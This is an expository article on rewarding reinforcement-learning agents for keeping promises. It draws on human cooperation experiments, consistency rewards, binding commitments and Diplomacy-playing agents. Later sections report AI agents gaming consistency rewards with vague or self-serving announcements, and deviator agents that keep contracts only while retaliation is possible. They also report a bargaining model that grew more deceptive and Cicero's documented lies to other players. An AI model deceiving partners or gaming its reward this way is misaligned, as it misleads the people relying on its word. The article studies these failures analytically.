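# Training commitment-keeping and social preferences into reinforcement-learning agents

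## How promises and guilt sustain cooperation among people, and what learning agents lack

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if everyone does so. Overfishing is the textbook example. People cooperate more in these situations when they can talk beforehand, and many keep promises that nobody can enforce. Computer scientists now put artificial agents into the same situations, often after training them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. Such an agent has no reason to keep a promise unless doing so increases its reward. Some researchers therefore also reward agents for doing what they said they would, for instance, or penalize them for earning more than others. The human evidence matters to these designs because economists disagree about why people keep promises.

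### The fishery game and cheap talk

Picture two boats that fish the same bay. Each crew can hold back, so that enough fish remain to breed, or take all it can. To cooperate is to take the action that serves the group, here holding back. To defect is to serve oneself at the group's expense. One crew's earnings depend on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
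| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Overfishing earns a crew 4 instead of 3 if its partner holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner overfishes. Overfishing is better by 1 in either case, but two crews that reason this way earn 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

If the crews can talk by radio, standard theory predicts that their messages will have no effect in this game. The messages are cheap talk, which means that sending them doesn't lower a crew's payoff and they bind nobody. A pledge to hold back doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so the crew that made it still earns 1 more by breaking it. The pledge also carries no information. A crew that plans to overfish earns 4 rather than 1 if the other crew holds back, so it has good reason to make the same pledge as an honest crew, and a sensible listener ignores both. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping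 with Tragedies of the Commons*, contrasts this with coordination games, where the players' interests align. Two crews that only want to keep their nets from tangling have good reason to announce their routes truthfully and follow them.

In theory, repeating the game does not help if everyone knows which season is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the final season, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the season before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

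### What people do when they can talk

People do not behave this way. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used a laboratory version of the fishery to compare agreements alone, sanctions alone, and agreements backed by sanctions that the participants themselves applied. Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round and divided them between two markets. One market paid a flat 5 cents a token. In the other, which represented the fishery, each token paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the whole group had put there. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the shared market. Self-interested players would put in 8 each, 64 in all, and in the ten-token version each would then earn 66 cents a round instead of 91.

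*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives results for the 25-token version, where the temptation to overuse was greater. Yields are percentages of the maximum the group could have earned from the shared market, and the last column shows the share of decisions that broke an agreement.

| Arrangement | Yield | Yield after fines and fees | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 21% | – | – |
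| One discussion | 55% | – | 25% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 67% | – |
| Discussion, and fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% | 4% |

With 10 tokens, repeated discussion alone lifted the yield from 34% to 99%.

Discussion seems to do more than help people work out the best plan. When Moir told participants the best plan outright, in an experiment that Ostrom describes, overuse fell in the next round only. Reproach is a more serious rival explanation. Choices were anonymous, but everyone could see when the total exceeded the agreement, and people complained. Ostrom quotes one such complaint, "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon." Offenders then tended to return to the promised level. Scolding is a mild sanction, so the figures for repeated discussion reflect both conscience and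 social pressure. Groups that met only once had no later chance to scold anyone, yet they kept three quarters of their agreements and more than doubled the yield.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), a large effect for social psychology. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. Artificial agents usually exchange text or symbols, so 0.46 is the fairer comparison for them.

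Economists have mostly used a simpler game to study what promises do without face-to-face contact or scolding. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students as A and B to play once. A could stay out, which paid both players $5, or trust B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling paid B $10, and it paid A $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. Because of the die, an A who got nothing could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1. A selfish B would keep the $14, and an A who foresaw this would stay out.

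Without messages, 44% of Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written note, 67% did, and the share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. When A wrote to B instead, only 39% of Bs chose to roll, so contact between the players was not enough to raise the rate. Across the two versions with notes from B, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll chose to do so, against 33% of those who made no promise. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of person who makes promises, since the students decided for themselves what to write, but this does not affect the rise from 44% to 67%.

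*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether the Bs were simply worried about what the experimenters would think of them. It used a double-blind procedure, which hides participants' choices from outside observers. Its data were statistically indistinguishable from the original study's, which suggests an internal motive.

### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the result to guilt aversion, meaning that people suffer when they believe they have given others less than those others expected. On this account, a promise works only through beliefs. When B promises to roll, B assumes that A now counts on it, and the more B thinks A expects a roll, the guiltier B would feel about keeping the $14. The experimenters asked Bs to guess how confident the As were that Bs would roll, and paid for accurate guesses. In the main version with notes from B, Bs who rolled guessed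 73% on average, and those who did not roll guessed 45%.

A simpler rival account is that people may value keeping their word for its own sake, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg objected that a dislike of lying can explain unselfish choices only where somebody could have lied, whereas guilt aversion can also explain the choices of Bs who rolled without having sent a message. They also argued that guilt aversion explains why poker players bluff without remorse, because nobody at the table expects the truth.

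Their evidence is limited because promises and expectations rise together. Someone who means to roll for another reason, such as generosity, will probably assume that others can foresee it, in which case the belief results from the choice rather than causing it. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two. Its 192 participants chatted in pairs by computer before learning which of the two would decide the outcome. The decider then faced B's choice from the trust game, with euros in place of dollars. In half of the pairs, the computer first replaced the recipient with someone from another pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat, but the recipient didn't know. A recipient who had received a promise from someone else therefore expected as much as one who had received it from the decider, and the decider could know this.

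Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they faced the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time when they were switched to someone who had received another decider's promise. If disappointed expectations were what mattered, the switch should have made no difference, because deciders' estimates of what the recipient expected were not significantly different (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). A comparison among switched deciders who had made a promise is even stronger evidence against the expectation account. Those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else gave higher estimates of what the partner expected than those whose new partner had received none, yet the two groups rolled at nearly the same rate (54% and 52%).

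This is strong evidence that promises have some effect of their own. It does not rule out guilt over disappointed expectations as a second motive, because in Vanberg's regressions the decider's belief about the recipient still predicted rolling after controlling for promises and switches. He also notes that both accounts leave room for guilt. They differ over whether the trigger is an outcome worse than the other person expected or a broken obligation.

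Other experiments support different explanations of why communication raises cooperation. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form note with a ready-made promise that B could send or withhold. Behavior was then much the same as with no messages. If giving one's word were enough, the ready-made promise should have worked about as well as a handwritten one. Charness and Dufwenberg interpret their results as mainly favoring guilt aversion. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) gives promises an even smaller role, at least in face-to-face conversation. Talking raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. Promises still mattered, but the paper attributes roughly 74% of the increase to type recognition, meaning that people used the conversation to judge whether the other person was cooperative and acted on that judgment.

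The dispute matters for designing a training reward because the two accounts suggest different rewards. If people value their word as such, the natural counterpart is a consistency reward, which rewards an agent for acting as it announced or penalizes it for not doing so. A designer can compute this from a record of messages and actions. If people keep promises to avoid guilt, the reward needs a term that grows with the gap between what the partner expected and what the partner got, so the designer has to estimate the partner's expectation. The two rewards differ when a partner never believed the promise, since only a consistency reward penalizes the breach, and when a partner expects cooperation that nobody promised, since only guilt applies. An agent can also avoid either penalty without cooperating. It can avoid the consistency penalty by announcing that it will defect, or by staying silent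 if the rules allow it, and it can avoid guilt by keeping its partner's expectations low.

### How a learning agent acquires a motive

A reinforcement-learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. At first the policy is close to random. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions the training algorithm makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely and other actions less likely. The reward that comes from the game itself is called the extrinsic reward.

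When such an agent runs a fishing boat and learns only from the extrinsic reward, it tries both holding back and overfishing. Overfishing earns 1 more against any given partner, so the policy drifts toward it. Letting the agents talk by radio changes little. A pledge that induces the partner to hold back raises the sender's reward whether or not it is true, so training reinforces making such pledges but not keeping them. A partner that is also learning earns more by ignoring the pledge, so both end up overfishing, roughly as game theorists predicted selfish players would.

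Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent can treat its partners as part of the environment, and that the mathematics of single-agent learning then holds exactly, but only while the partners stay fixed. When several agents train at once, each agent's best response keeps changing as its partners learn. Many researchers train agents by self-play, in which an agent's partners are copies or past versions of itself. This gives an unlimited supply of partners, but the agent meets only partners with the same history and the same training reward.

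A designer can make promises count by adding an intrinsic reward, a term in the training reward that the game does not supply. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 whenever an agent pledges to hold back and then overfishes. If its partner holds back, breaking the pledge earns the agent 4 − 2 = 2, while keeping it earns 3. If the partner overfishes, breaking the pledge earns 1 − 2 = −1, while keeping it earns 0. With these payoffs, any penalty above 1 makes keeping the pledge better in both cases.

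The penalty is an imperfect substitute for conscience. A person who breaks a promise to a stranger in an unfamiliar game can feel bad right away. An agent typically receives no further penalties after training ends. It has only the policy that the penalties shaped, and that policy may depend on messages, partners or payoffs specific to its training.

An intrinsic reward differs from a fine, even if both have the same effect on the learner's total reward. A fine applies to anyone in the game who breaks the rule, but somebody has to detect the breach and usually pay to punish it. This is why Ostrom's groups had a yield of only 9% after costs when members could fine each other but not talk. An intrinsic reward is built into one agent's training, so it needs no enforcement after training ends, but it doesn't restrain a partner trained without it.

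Outside sanctions increase cooperation in many experiments. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, puts the effect of rewards on cooperation at 0.51 and that of punishments at 0.70. It covers different experiments from Balliet's review, so these figures are only loosely comparable with his 1.01 for communication. Evidence on combining sanctions with communication is divided. Fines added to the yield in Ostrom's groups once people had talked, but *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a shared-resource experiment in which punishment by peers raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without informal agreements. The agreements themselves did help.

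### Two tests for a trained disposition

High scores in self-play are weak evidence that training has produced anything like promise-keeping. Two copies of an agent may cooperate because each has adapted to the other's signals and routines, and they may stop cooperating when paired with unfamiliar partners. A better test uses held-out partners, which the agent never met in training, and measures how often the agent still does what it announced and how much extrinsic reward the pair earns. The score should exclude intrinsic reward, since an agent could collect all of it while the pair earns no extrinsic reward. A more demanding test also changes the game.

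The other test pairs the agent with a partner that lacks the disposition. The partner exploits the agent if it gains by defecting while the agent goes on cooperating. Suppose an agent always pledges to hold back and always does so, and it shares the bay for ten seasons with a partner that always overfishes. The agent earns nothing and the partner earns 40, whereas two overfishing crews would have earned 10 each. The penalty that produced 3 apiece in self-play has left the agent worse off than if it had never learned to keep its word.

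That loss depends on what the agent promises. Ostrom observes that people who share real resources often make contingent promises, agreeing to hold back provided that others do. An agent that made this promise and started overfishing after its partner's first breach would earn 0 in the first season and 1 in each of the other nine. Its total of 9 is one less than each crew gets when both always overfish, and its partner's total falls from 40 to 13.

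## Rewarding agents for doing what they announced

The simplest consistency reward subtracts a penalty k from an agent's training reward whenever its action differs from the one it announced. The fishery's payoffs, which are the standard payoffs from here on, give one agent the following training reward.

| Announcement | Action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
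| Cooperate | Defect | 4 − k | 1 − k |
| Defect | Defect | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 − k | −k |

The first two rows show that any k above 1 makes keeping a promise to cooperate the better choice, whatever the partner does. In other games, k has to exceed the largest possible gain from defecting, so a penalty of 2 would be too small if every payoff were ten times larger.

The penalty makes announcements believable, but it gives agents no reason to announce cooperation. When both agents bear a penalty above 1, each does what it announced, so choosing an announcement amounts to choosing an action in the original game. Announcing defection then earns 1 more than announcing cooperation, whatever the partner announces. Two agents that have learned to always do what they announce will therefore both announce defection and earn 1 each.

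*Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2020) finds a similar problem in an economic model. Two partners promise each other some level of effort on a joint project and then choose how much to exert. Each does best by exerting slightly less than the other, but breaking a promise has a psychological cost. Nobody exerts any effort if this cost is either low or high. A high cost ties each partner's effort to its promise, so the partners are likely to undercut each other's promises instead. Intermediate costs lead to maximal promises and substantial effort, and evolution in the model tends to select them. With intermediate costs, each partner can still respond when the other commits to working harder. The prisoner's dilemma lacks this effect because defecting is the best response whatever the other player does.

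### Conditional promises

A different kind of promise solves the problem between agents that both bear the penalty. Suppose an agent can announce either "I will defect" or "I will cooperate if you promise the same, otherwise I will defect." The penalty now applies when an agent departs from what its announcement requires, given what its partner announced. Two agents that both make the conditional promise must cooperate, and with k above 1 they do. If only one makes it, both defect. The announcements therefore lead to these rewards:

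| | Partner makes the conditional promise | Partner announces defection |
|---|---|---|
| Make the conditional promise | 3 | 1 |
| Announce defection | 1 | 1 |

An agent can no longer get 4 by announcing defection to a partner that has promised to cooperate, because the partner's promise now requires it to defect as well. Mutual promising is an equilibrium, since either agent would drop from 3 to 1 by announcing defection instead. Mutual announcements of defection are also an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because the conditional promise never earns less than announcing defection and earns more whenever the partner might make it too. Agents that try announcements at random during training should therefore drift toward promising.

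Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, credit Kalai and colleagues (2010) with showing that commitments of this kind can stabilize cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also point out that if my commitment depends on yours and yours on mine, the conditions can refer to each other without end. A fixed phrase avoids this, because a program only has to check whether both agents sent it. Krellner and Han (2023), in *Words are not Wind*, compare such a joint commitment to marriage vows, where one person's "yes" has no consequences if the other says no.

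### Partners without the penalty

A partner trained on extrinsic reward alone can make the same conditional promise and then defect. The keeper, whose own promise now requires it to cooperate, gets 0 and the partner gets 4. Even a keeper that foresaw the defection would cooperate, because its training reward for defecting would be 1 − k, which is less than 0.

The reward lost this way depends on how common such partners are. Suppose a share p of all partners keep the conditional promise and the rest make it and defect. A keeper then earns 3p on average. A promise-breaker earns 4 from keepers and 1 from other breakers, which averages 3p + 1. An agent that announces defection to everyone earns 1. Keeping the promise beats announcing defection only if more than a third of partners are keepers. Breakers earn 1 more than keepers in any mixture, so keepers will lose if developers select agents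 by extrinsic reward.

A designer can limit the damage by changing when the penalty applies. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) analyzes a sender who is penalized for every lie, and alternatively one who is penalized only when the receiver trusted the lie and was harmed by it. The paper concerns lies about facts, but a consistency reward could use a similar rule and subtract k for a broken promise only if the partner cooperated. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. Keeping the promise then earns 3q and breaking it earns (4 − k)q + (1 − q), so keeping it is better when q exceeds 1/k. With k = 2, the agent keeps its word only to partners that are more likely than not to cooperate. A larger k makes the agent keep its word more often but also makes it easier to exploit.

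This rule works only if the agent can estimate q, and it has little information for doing so in a single meeting with a stranger. In Krellner and Han's model, reputation supplies that information. Players in a simulated population of 100 meet in random pairs, and everyone judges everyone else only by what they do after making a joint commitment. Observers distrust players who commit and then defect, unless the observers misperceive the defection. The strategy of committing only with trusted partners, and cooperating only within a commitment, became very common and produced high levels of cooperation. A promise-breaker can still exploit partners who haven't yet learned of its defections, and everyone in this model starts out trusting.

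### Consistency rewards in practice

No published work appears to have trained agents in a social dilemma by rewarding them for keeping promises to one another. Researchers have measured consistency more often than they have rewarded it. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) rewarded agents for influencing others and separately measured "speaker consistency", or how reliably an agent paired a given symbol with a given action. This measure would be a poor reward for promise-keeping, because an agent that sent "cooperate" before every defection, and at no other time, would count as perfectly consistent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) compares public promises with actions, but as a test of language models.

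The closest implemented rewards concern whether a language model follows its own written plan. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trains models that operate phone apps by writing out some reasoning and then issuing an action, such as a tap. The reward is a weighted average

r = λR<sub>AM</sub> + (1 − λ)R<sub>Cons</sub>,

where R<sub>AM</sub> measures how well the action matches a known correct action, R<sub>Cons</sub> measures whether it matches the intention stated in the reasoning, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. *Plan Before Search* (2026) rewards a search agent when the words in its planned sub-questions overlap with its reasoning at the corresponding steps. An overlap score above 0.25 earns the full plan reward.

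Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, argue that when a plan and an action disagree, a consistency reward does not determine which of them should change. A model that plans to tap the right button and then opens the wrong app can become consistent by fixing the action, or by writing a plan that justifies the wrong app. Their method does not change the reward. It uses a known correct action to find cases where the plan was right and the action wrong. In those cases, it shields the words of the plan from the negative training signal and trains the model to prefer the correct action after the same reasoning.

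With this method, the model completed 69% of 116 tasks in a test of phone use, ten more tasks than a model trained only on whether its actions were correct (60%). On a separate test, the share of actions that matched the stated plan rose from 84% to 90%. A variant that corrected wrong actions without first checking the plan completed one more task than the baseline, but its consistency fell to 80%, so improving a model's actions doesn't necessarily make them match its plans more often. None of these models was trained with a consistency reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a reward leads a model to change a correct plan or action to match a wrong one.

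In the prisoner's dilemma, the simple penalty k has this weakness. An agent can avoid the penalty either by cooperating as promised or by announcing defection. The equivalent of PACT would treat the promise to cooperate as correct and change only the action. But a phone task has a known correct action, and the phone agent's plan has no listener who could take advantage of it. In a social dilemma, the right action may depend on the partner. Training an agent to cooperate whenever it has promised to would help it with a partner that keeps its promises but hurt it with one that breaks them.

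Some evolutionary models of cheap talk include a cost similar to the penalty. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), players may signal or stay silent before they act. All players incur a cost, representing the effort of reasoning, except those who always signal and cooperate or always stay silent and defect. The cost is the same for players who signal and then defect as for those who make a conditional promise, signalling but cooperating only with others who signal. A consistency reward that checked only whether an announcement of cooperation led to cooperation would also penalize players who kept a conditional promise. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) finds that cooperation peaks at intermediate reasoning costs when players interact in a structured population, so a higher cost isn't always better there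 either.

### Commitments that agents cannot break

Zhu and colleagues make agreements binding instead of rewarding agents for consistency. At every step, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and accepts or rejects the whole set. If every agent accepts, the environment carries out the proposed actions, so no agent can accept a deal and then defect. If any agent refuses, all of them choose freely. With the standard payoffs, this produces the same table as the conditional promise, without any penalty.

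Each agent maximizes only its own extrinsic reward and learns three policies: what to propose, when to accept, and what to do without an agreement. The training method, differentiable commitment learning, updates an agent's proposals based partly on how the change will affect its partners' probability of accepting. It does this by differentiating through the partners' policies, or through the agent's estimates of them. An optional term penalizes proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

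In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always earned an agent 1 more than cooperating, as it does with the standard payoffs, agents with the new method learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments under a contract. In a second game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of squares, and each step forward raised an agent's reward by 1 but lowered the other's by 2. Only the agents with the new method learned to hold back.

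In a third game, no single-round agreement could benefit both agents. If they chose different actions, one gained 2 and the other lost 1. Otherwise, both got 0. Once agents could commit to several rounds, they took turns gaining 2, which averages 0.5 per round for each. In a game where contributions to a common pool were multiplied by 1.5, agents in groups of two to ten accepted the joint proposal more than 99% of the time.

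These agents are hard to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reject an agreement under which they would cooperate and their partner would defect, and they then defect. They accept agreements under which only their partner cooperates. Their probability of cooperating without an agreement fell to zero, so training gave them no disposition to cooperate that would remain if the enforcement mechanism were removed. A consistency reward, by contrast, needs no enforcement but leaves an agent open to exploitation.

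### Learning to communicate from payoffs alone

Messages can become informative without a consistency reward or enforcement if the sender's and receiver's interests overlap enough. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning algorithm that advises a decision maker, such as a rental platform's algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. The algorithm, as sender, observes a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message. The decision maker, as receiver, then chooses a number y. The receiver's payoff is highest when y equals x, and the sender's is highest when y equals x + b, where b measures their disagreement. Each payoff falls by the square of y's distance from that ideal. The sender uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each situation and favors messages with high estimates. The receiver knows the sender's current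 policy and responds as well as possible.

With b = 0 in the baseline setting, every outcome that learning can settle on achieves at least 98% of the potential gain from full information, even if the messages carry no information at first. Learning may stop short of full information because the sender keeps trying random messages. This makes the receiver react cautiously to every message, and the sender compensates by exaggerating.

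When b is above 0, learning never settles. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the sender uses one message for all high values of x and reports lower values almost exactly, but the messages it uses keep changing. For each low value, the sender does better by sending the message that currently stands for the next value up, so it starts to overstate x, and the receiver adjusts. Both still earn more than in the best equilibrium of the classic theory.

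This doesn't carry over to promises in the prisoner's dilemma. In the advice game, a sender that observes a low x wants a fairly low y, so it has a reason to send a different message than it would if x were high. In the fishery, every crew has a reason to send the same pledge, and the receiver does best to defect whatever it believes.

Assuming that the receiver knows the sender's current policy also makes communication easier. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let both sides learn. They warn that the sender's nearly random messages early in training can destroy trust, after which the receiver ignores all messages. Their remedy includes a constraint that pushes the sender toward messages the receiver benefits from following. A recommendation to cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma could never satisfy this constraint.

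Where interests conflict more sharply, learning from payoffs can make messages less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to maximize its earnings in bargaining. Deception increased, even though the model was not directly rewarded for it and another training term kept the model close to its original behavior. When buyer and seller trained together, they reached a one-sided outcome that lost part of the joint gains from trade.

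### Gaming the consistency reward

An agent can avoid a consistency penalty by making an announcement so vague that no action contradicts it, such as "I will do what is best for the bay." *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) suggests one remedy. In its highway simulation, a car announces a set of maneuvers, restricts itself to them, and must use each one at least once, so it can't pad the list with maneuvers it never intends to use. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this rule would force an agent to name exactly one action. The car complied because the researchers wrote its driving rules by hand, so whether a learning agent would follow such a rule remains open.

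People use vagueness in this way too. *Malleable Lies* analyzes a television game show in which contestants talked before playing a variant of the prisoner's dilemma for high stakes. Contestants whose statements were conditional or merely implied cooperation were less likely to cooperate. How far this counts against conditional promises depends largely on who can check the condition. A program can tell from the messages whether "if you promise the same" was satisfied, but not whether "if I feel I can trust you" was. A designer could restrict agents to a short menu of checkable promises, though this may work poorly with human partners, since a ready-made promise had little effect in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game.

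An agent can also collect the reward by announcing only what it would have done anyway, most simply by announcing that it will defect. The designer could add a bonus for making and keeping a promise to cooperate, but with the standard payoffs the bonus would have to exceed 1. A bonus that large rewards cooperation directly, so the agent will cooperate even with defectors. The designer could instead run the agent with its messages switched off and reward only the promises that changed its action, but an agent could game this too by defecting whenever it cannot send messages.

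Strict penalties may even encourage empty announcements. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) shows that two agents with the same goal can accidentally mislead each other if both announce a plan and then revise it in response to the other's. A consistency penalty would punish these revisions, making it safer to announce only actions that don't depend on the partner. In the paper's solution, a leader chooses and announces its action, and a follower adapts. This suits agents with a common goal, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that has promised nothing would respond to the leader's cooperation by defecting, so the follower has to make a promise too.

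## Diplomacy-playing agents that make agreements and break them

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 "supply centers". A player who captures 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then submit orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect simultaneously. Nothing they say in negotiation binds them. An army's attack on another of equal strength fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to a different player, so players who act alone make little progress.

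Two neighbors who promise to leave their shared border alone are in much the same position as the two fishing crews. If both keep the promise, they can send their armies elsewhere, but if only one does, the other can invade undefended territory. Unlike the crews in a single season, they meet every turn until the game ends, and whatever they gain together comes at the expense of the other five players.

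### Agents that sign contracts

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) started with agents that could play Diplomacy but not communicate. These agents had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers then stopped the learning and added hand-written negotiation rules, so whether an agent keeps an agreement depends mostly on those rules and only slightly on anything it learned.

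A contract in this study restricts what two agents may do in the coming turn. The simpler kind is a standard peace, under which neither agent moves against the other's units or supply centers. It takes effect if both agents offer it. To decide whether to offer peace, an agent simulates the turn many times with and without the contract, estimates its chance of winning from the resulting positions, and makes the offer if the contract improves that chance.

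The second kind of contract names the exact move of every unit on both sides. Each agent proposes one contract to every other player, then chooses a single contract from those it has made or received. A contract takes effect only if both parties choose it, so an agent that proposes only what suits itself will usually end up without one. The agents score each contract by multiplying the two sides' gains, a method from game theory called the Nash bargaining solution. A contract that adds 4 percentage points to one agent's chance of winning and 1 to the other's scores 4, while one that adds 2.5 to each scores 6.25. The gains are relative to what each side could expect without the contract, including from a contract with another player.

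At first the agents could not break contracts. Each mix of players played 10,000 games. When contracts named exact moves, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate, compared with up to 1.56 times as often under peace contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

### What breaking a contract earns

The researchers then made contracts non-binding and introduced agents that exploit them. The "Conditional Deviator" signs the same contracts as an honest negotiator. It then assumes that its partner will comply, and breaks the contract whenever its best available move looks better than the best move the contract allows. It won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators. A cruder agent that moved as if it had signed nothing also beat them comfortably. The honest negotiators had no defense because their rules required them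 to keep signing contracts with partners that had already broken several.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses, both of which leave an agent's behavior unchanged until somebody breaks a contract with it. A "Binary Negotiator" then refuses all further contracts with the offender for the rest of the game. A "Sanctioning Agent" changes its goal. Where it used to maximize its own chance of winning, V<sub>i</sub>, it now maximizes

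V<sub>i</sub> − αV<sub>j</sub>,

where V<sub>j</sub> is the offender's chance of winning. The researchers set α to 1, so taking a percentage point off the offender's chance is worth as much to the agent as adding one to its own.

Refusing further contracts with deviators considerably reduced their advantage, but they could still come out ahead when few of the other players did so. Punishing deviators worked better. Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents when the Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them.

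These deviators were easy to punish because they would break a contract for the slightest gain, often early in the game. A "Learned Deviator" honors every contract until a turn when the gain from breaking one is above a certain threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like the Conditional Deviator. The researchers searched for the thresholds that gave it the best results against six Sanctioning Agents.

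| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate relative to a Sanctioning Agent's | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Contracts honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

This agent has no disposition to keep promises, despite its very honest record. It complies because six punishers would retaliate against a breach, and it stops complying late in the game, when its partners can do little about it. Game theorists predict something similar in their argument about the last fishing season. Among honest negotiators that never retaliate, the same agent would presumably do better with thresholds that let it break contracts early, as the Conditional Deviator does. So an agent's high rate of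 kept promises among partners who punish breaches is poor evidence of how it would treat partners who don't.

Punishers also can't be relied on to keep punishing once they are free to adapt. A threat to punish is a kind of promise, and an agent that cares only about winning may do better to break it, because the move that hurts the offender is often not the one that most improves the punisher's own chances. Punishing hurts those chances more as more players break contracts. Kramár and colleagues considered Sanctioning Agents that could break contracts themselves or give up punishing, and found the population to be only at a "near-equilibrium", meaning that an agent could still gain a little by changing its behavior. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, acknowledge that this can gradually erode cooperation, and suggest that agents may need to meet again over several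 games or have reputations.

### How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two main parts. A planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. Its messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team had trained further on messages from about 40,000 online games between people.

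The two parts communicated through "intents". Before Cicero wrote to England, for example, the planning module gave the language model the moves Cicero currently planned for that turn, along with plausible moves for England that would help Cicero. The language model then wrote a message consistent with those moves.

To learn this, the model needed examples of messages paired with the plans behind them, but records of human games contain only the messages and the final moves. Because people lie, training on those pairs would have taught the model that a promise to stay out of Munich sometimes goes with an order to attack it. The team therefore trained a separate model to infer which moves a conversation pointed to, and left the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive out of that model's training data. They identified these turns by estimating how likely somebody was to complain on the next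 turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn."

This second model then labeled every message in the language model's training data. It generally labeled a liar's promise of peace with a peaceful plan, whatever the liar did afterwards. The filtering therefore left lies in the messages that Cicero's language model imitated, but changed the plans attached to them. As a result, the language model learned to promise peace when the planning module gave it a peaceful plan.

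Expert players judged 93% of messages from Cicero's language model consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. A filter then blocked messages that made the planned moves seem less likely, and it caught 65% of the mismatches in a test set. Cicero was built to be truthful when it discussed its plans, but another filter blocked messages that would lower its expected score, such as one that revealed a planned attack to its victim.

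Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who were not told they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These people had never met Cicero, which makes them held-out partners in the strict sense, so its ability to cooperate carried over to strangers, though only within Diplomacy.

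### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their method had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar". They argue that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then act on it, and that Cicero met neither requirement.

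In their main example of the first failure, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In an example of the second failure, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

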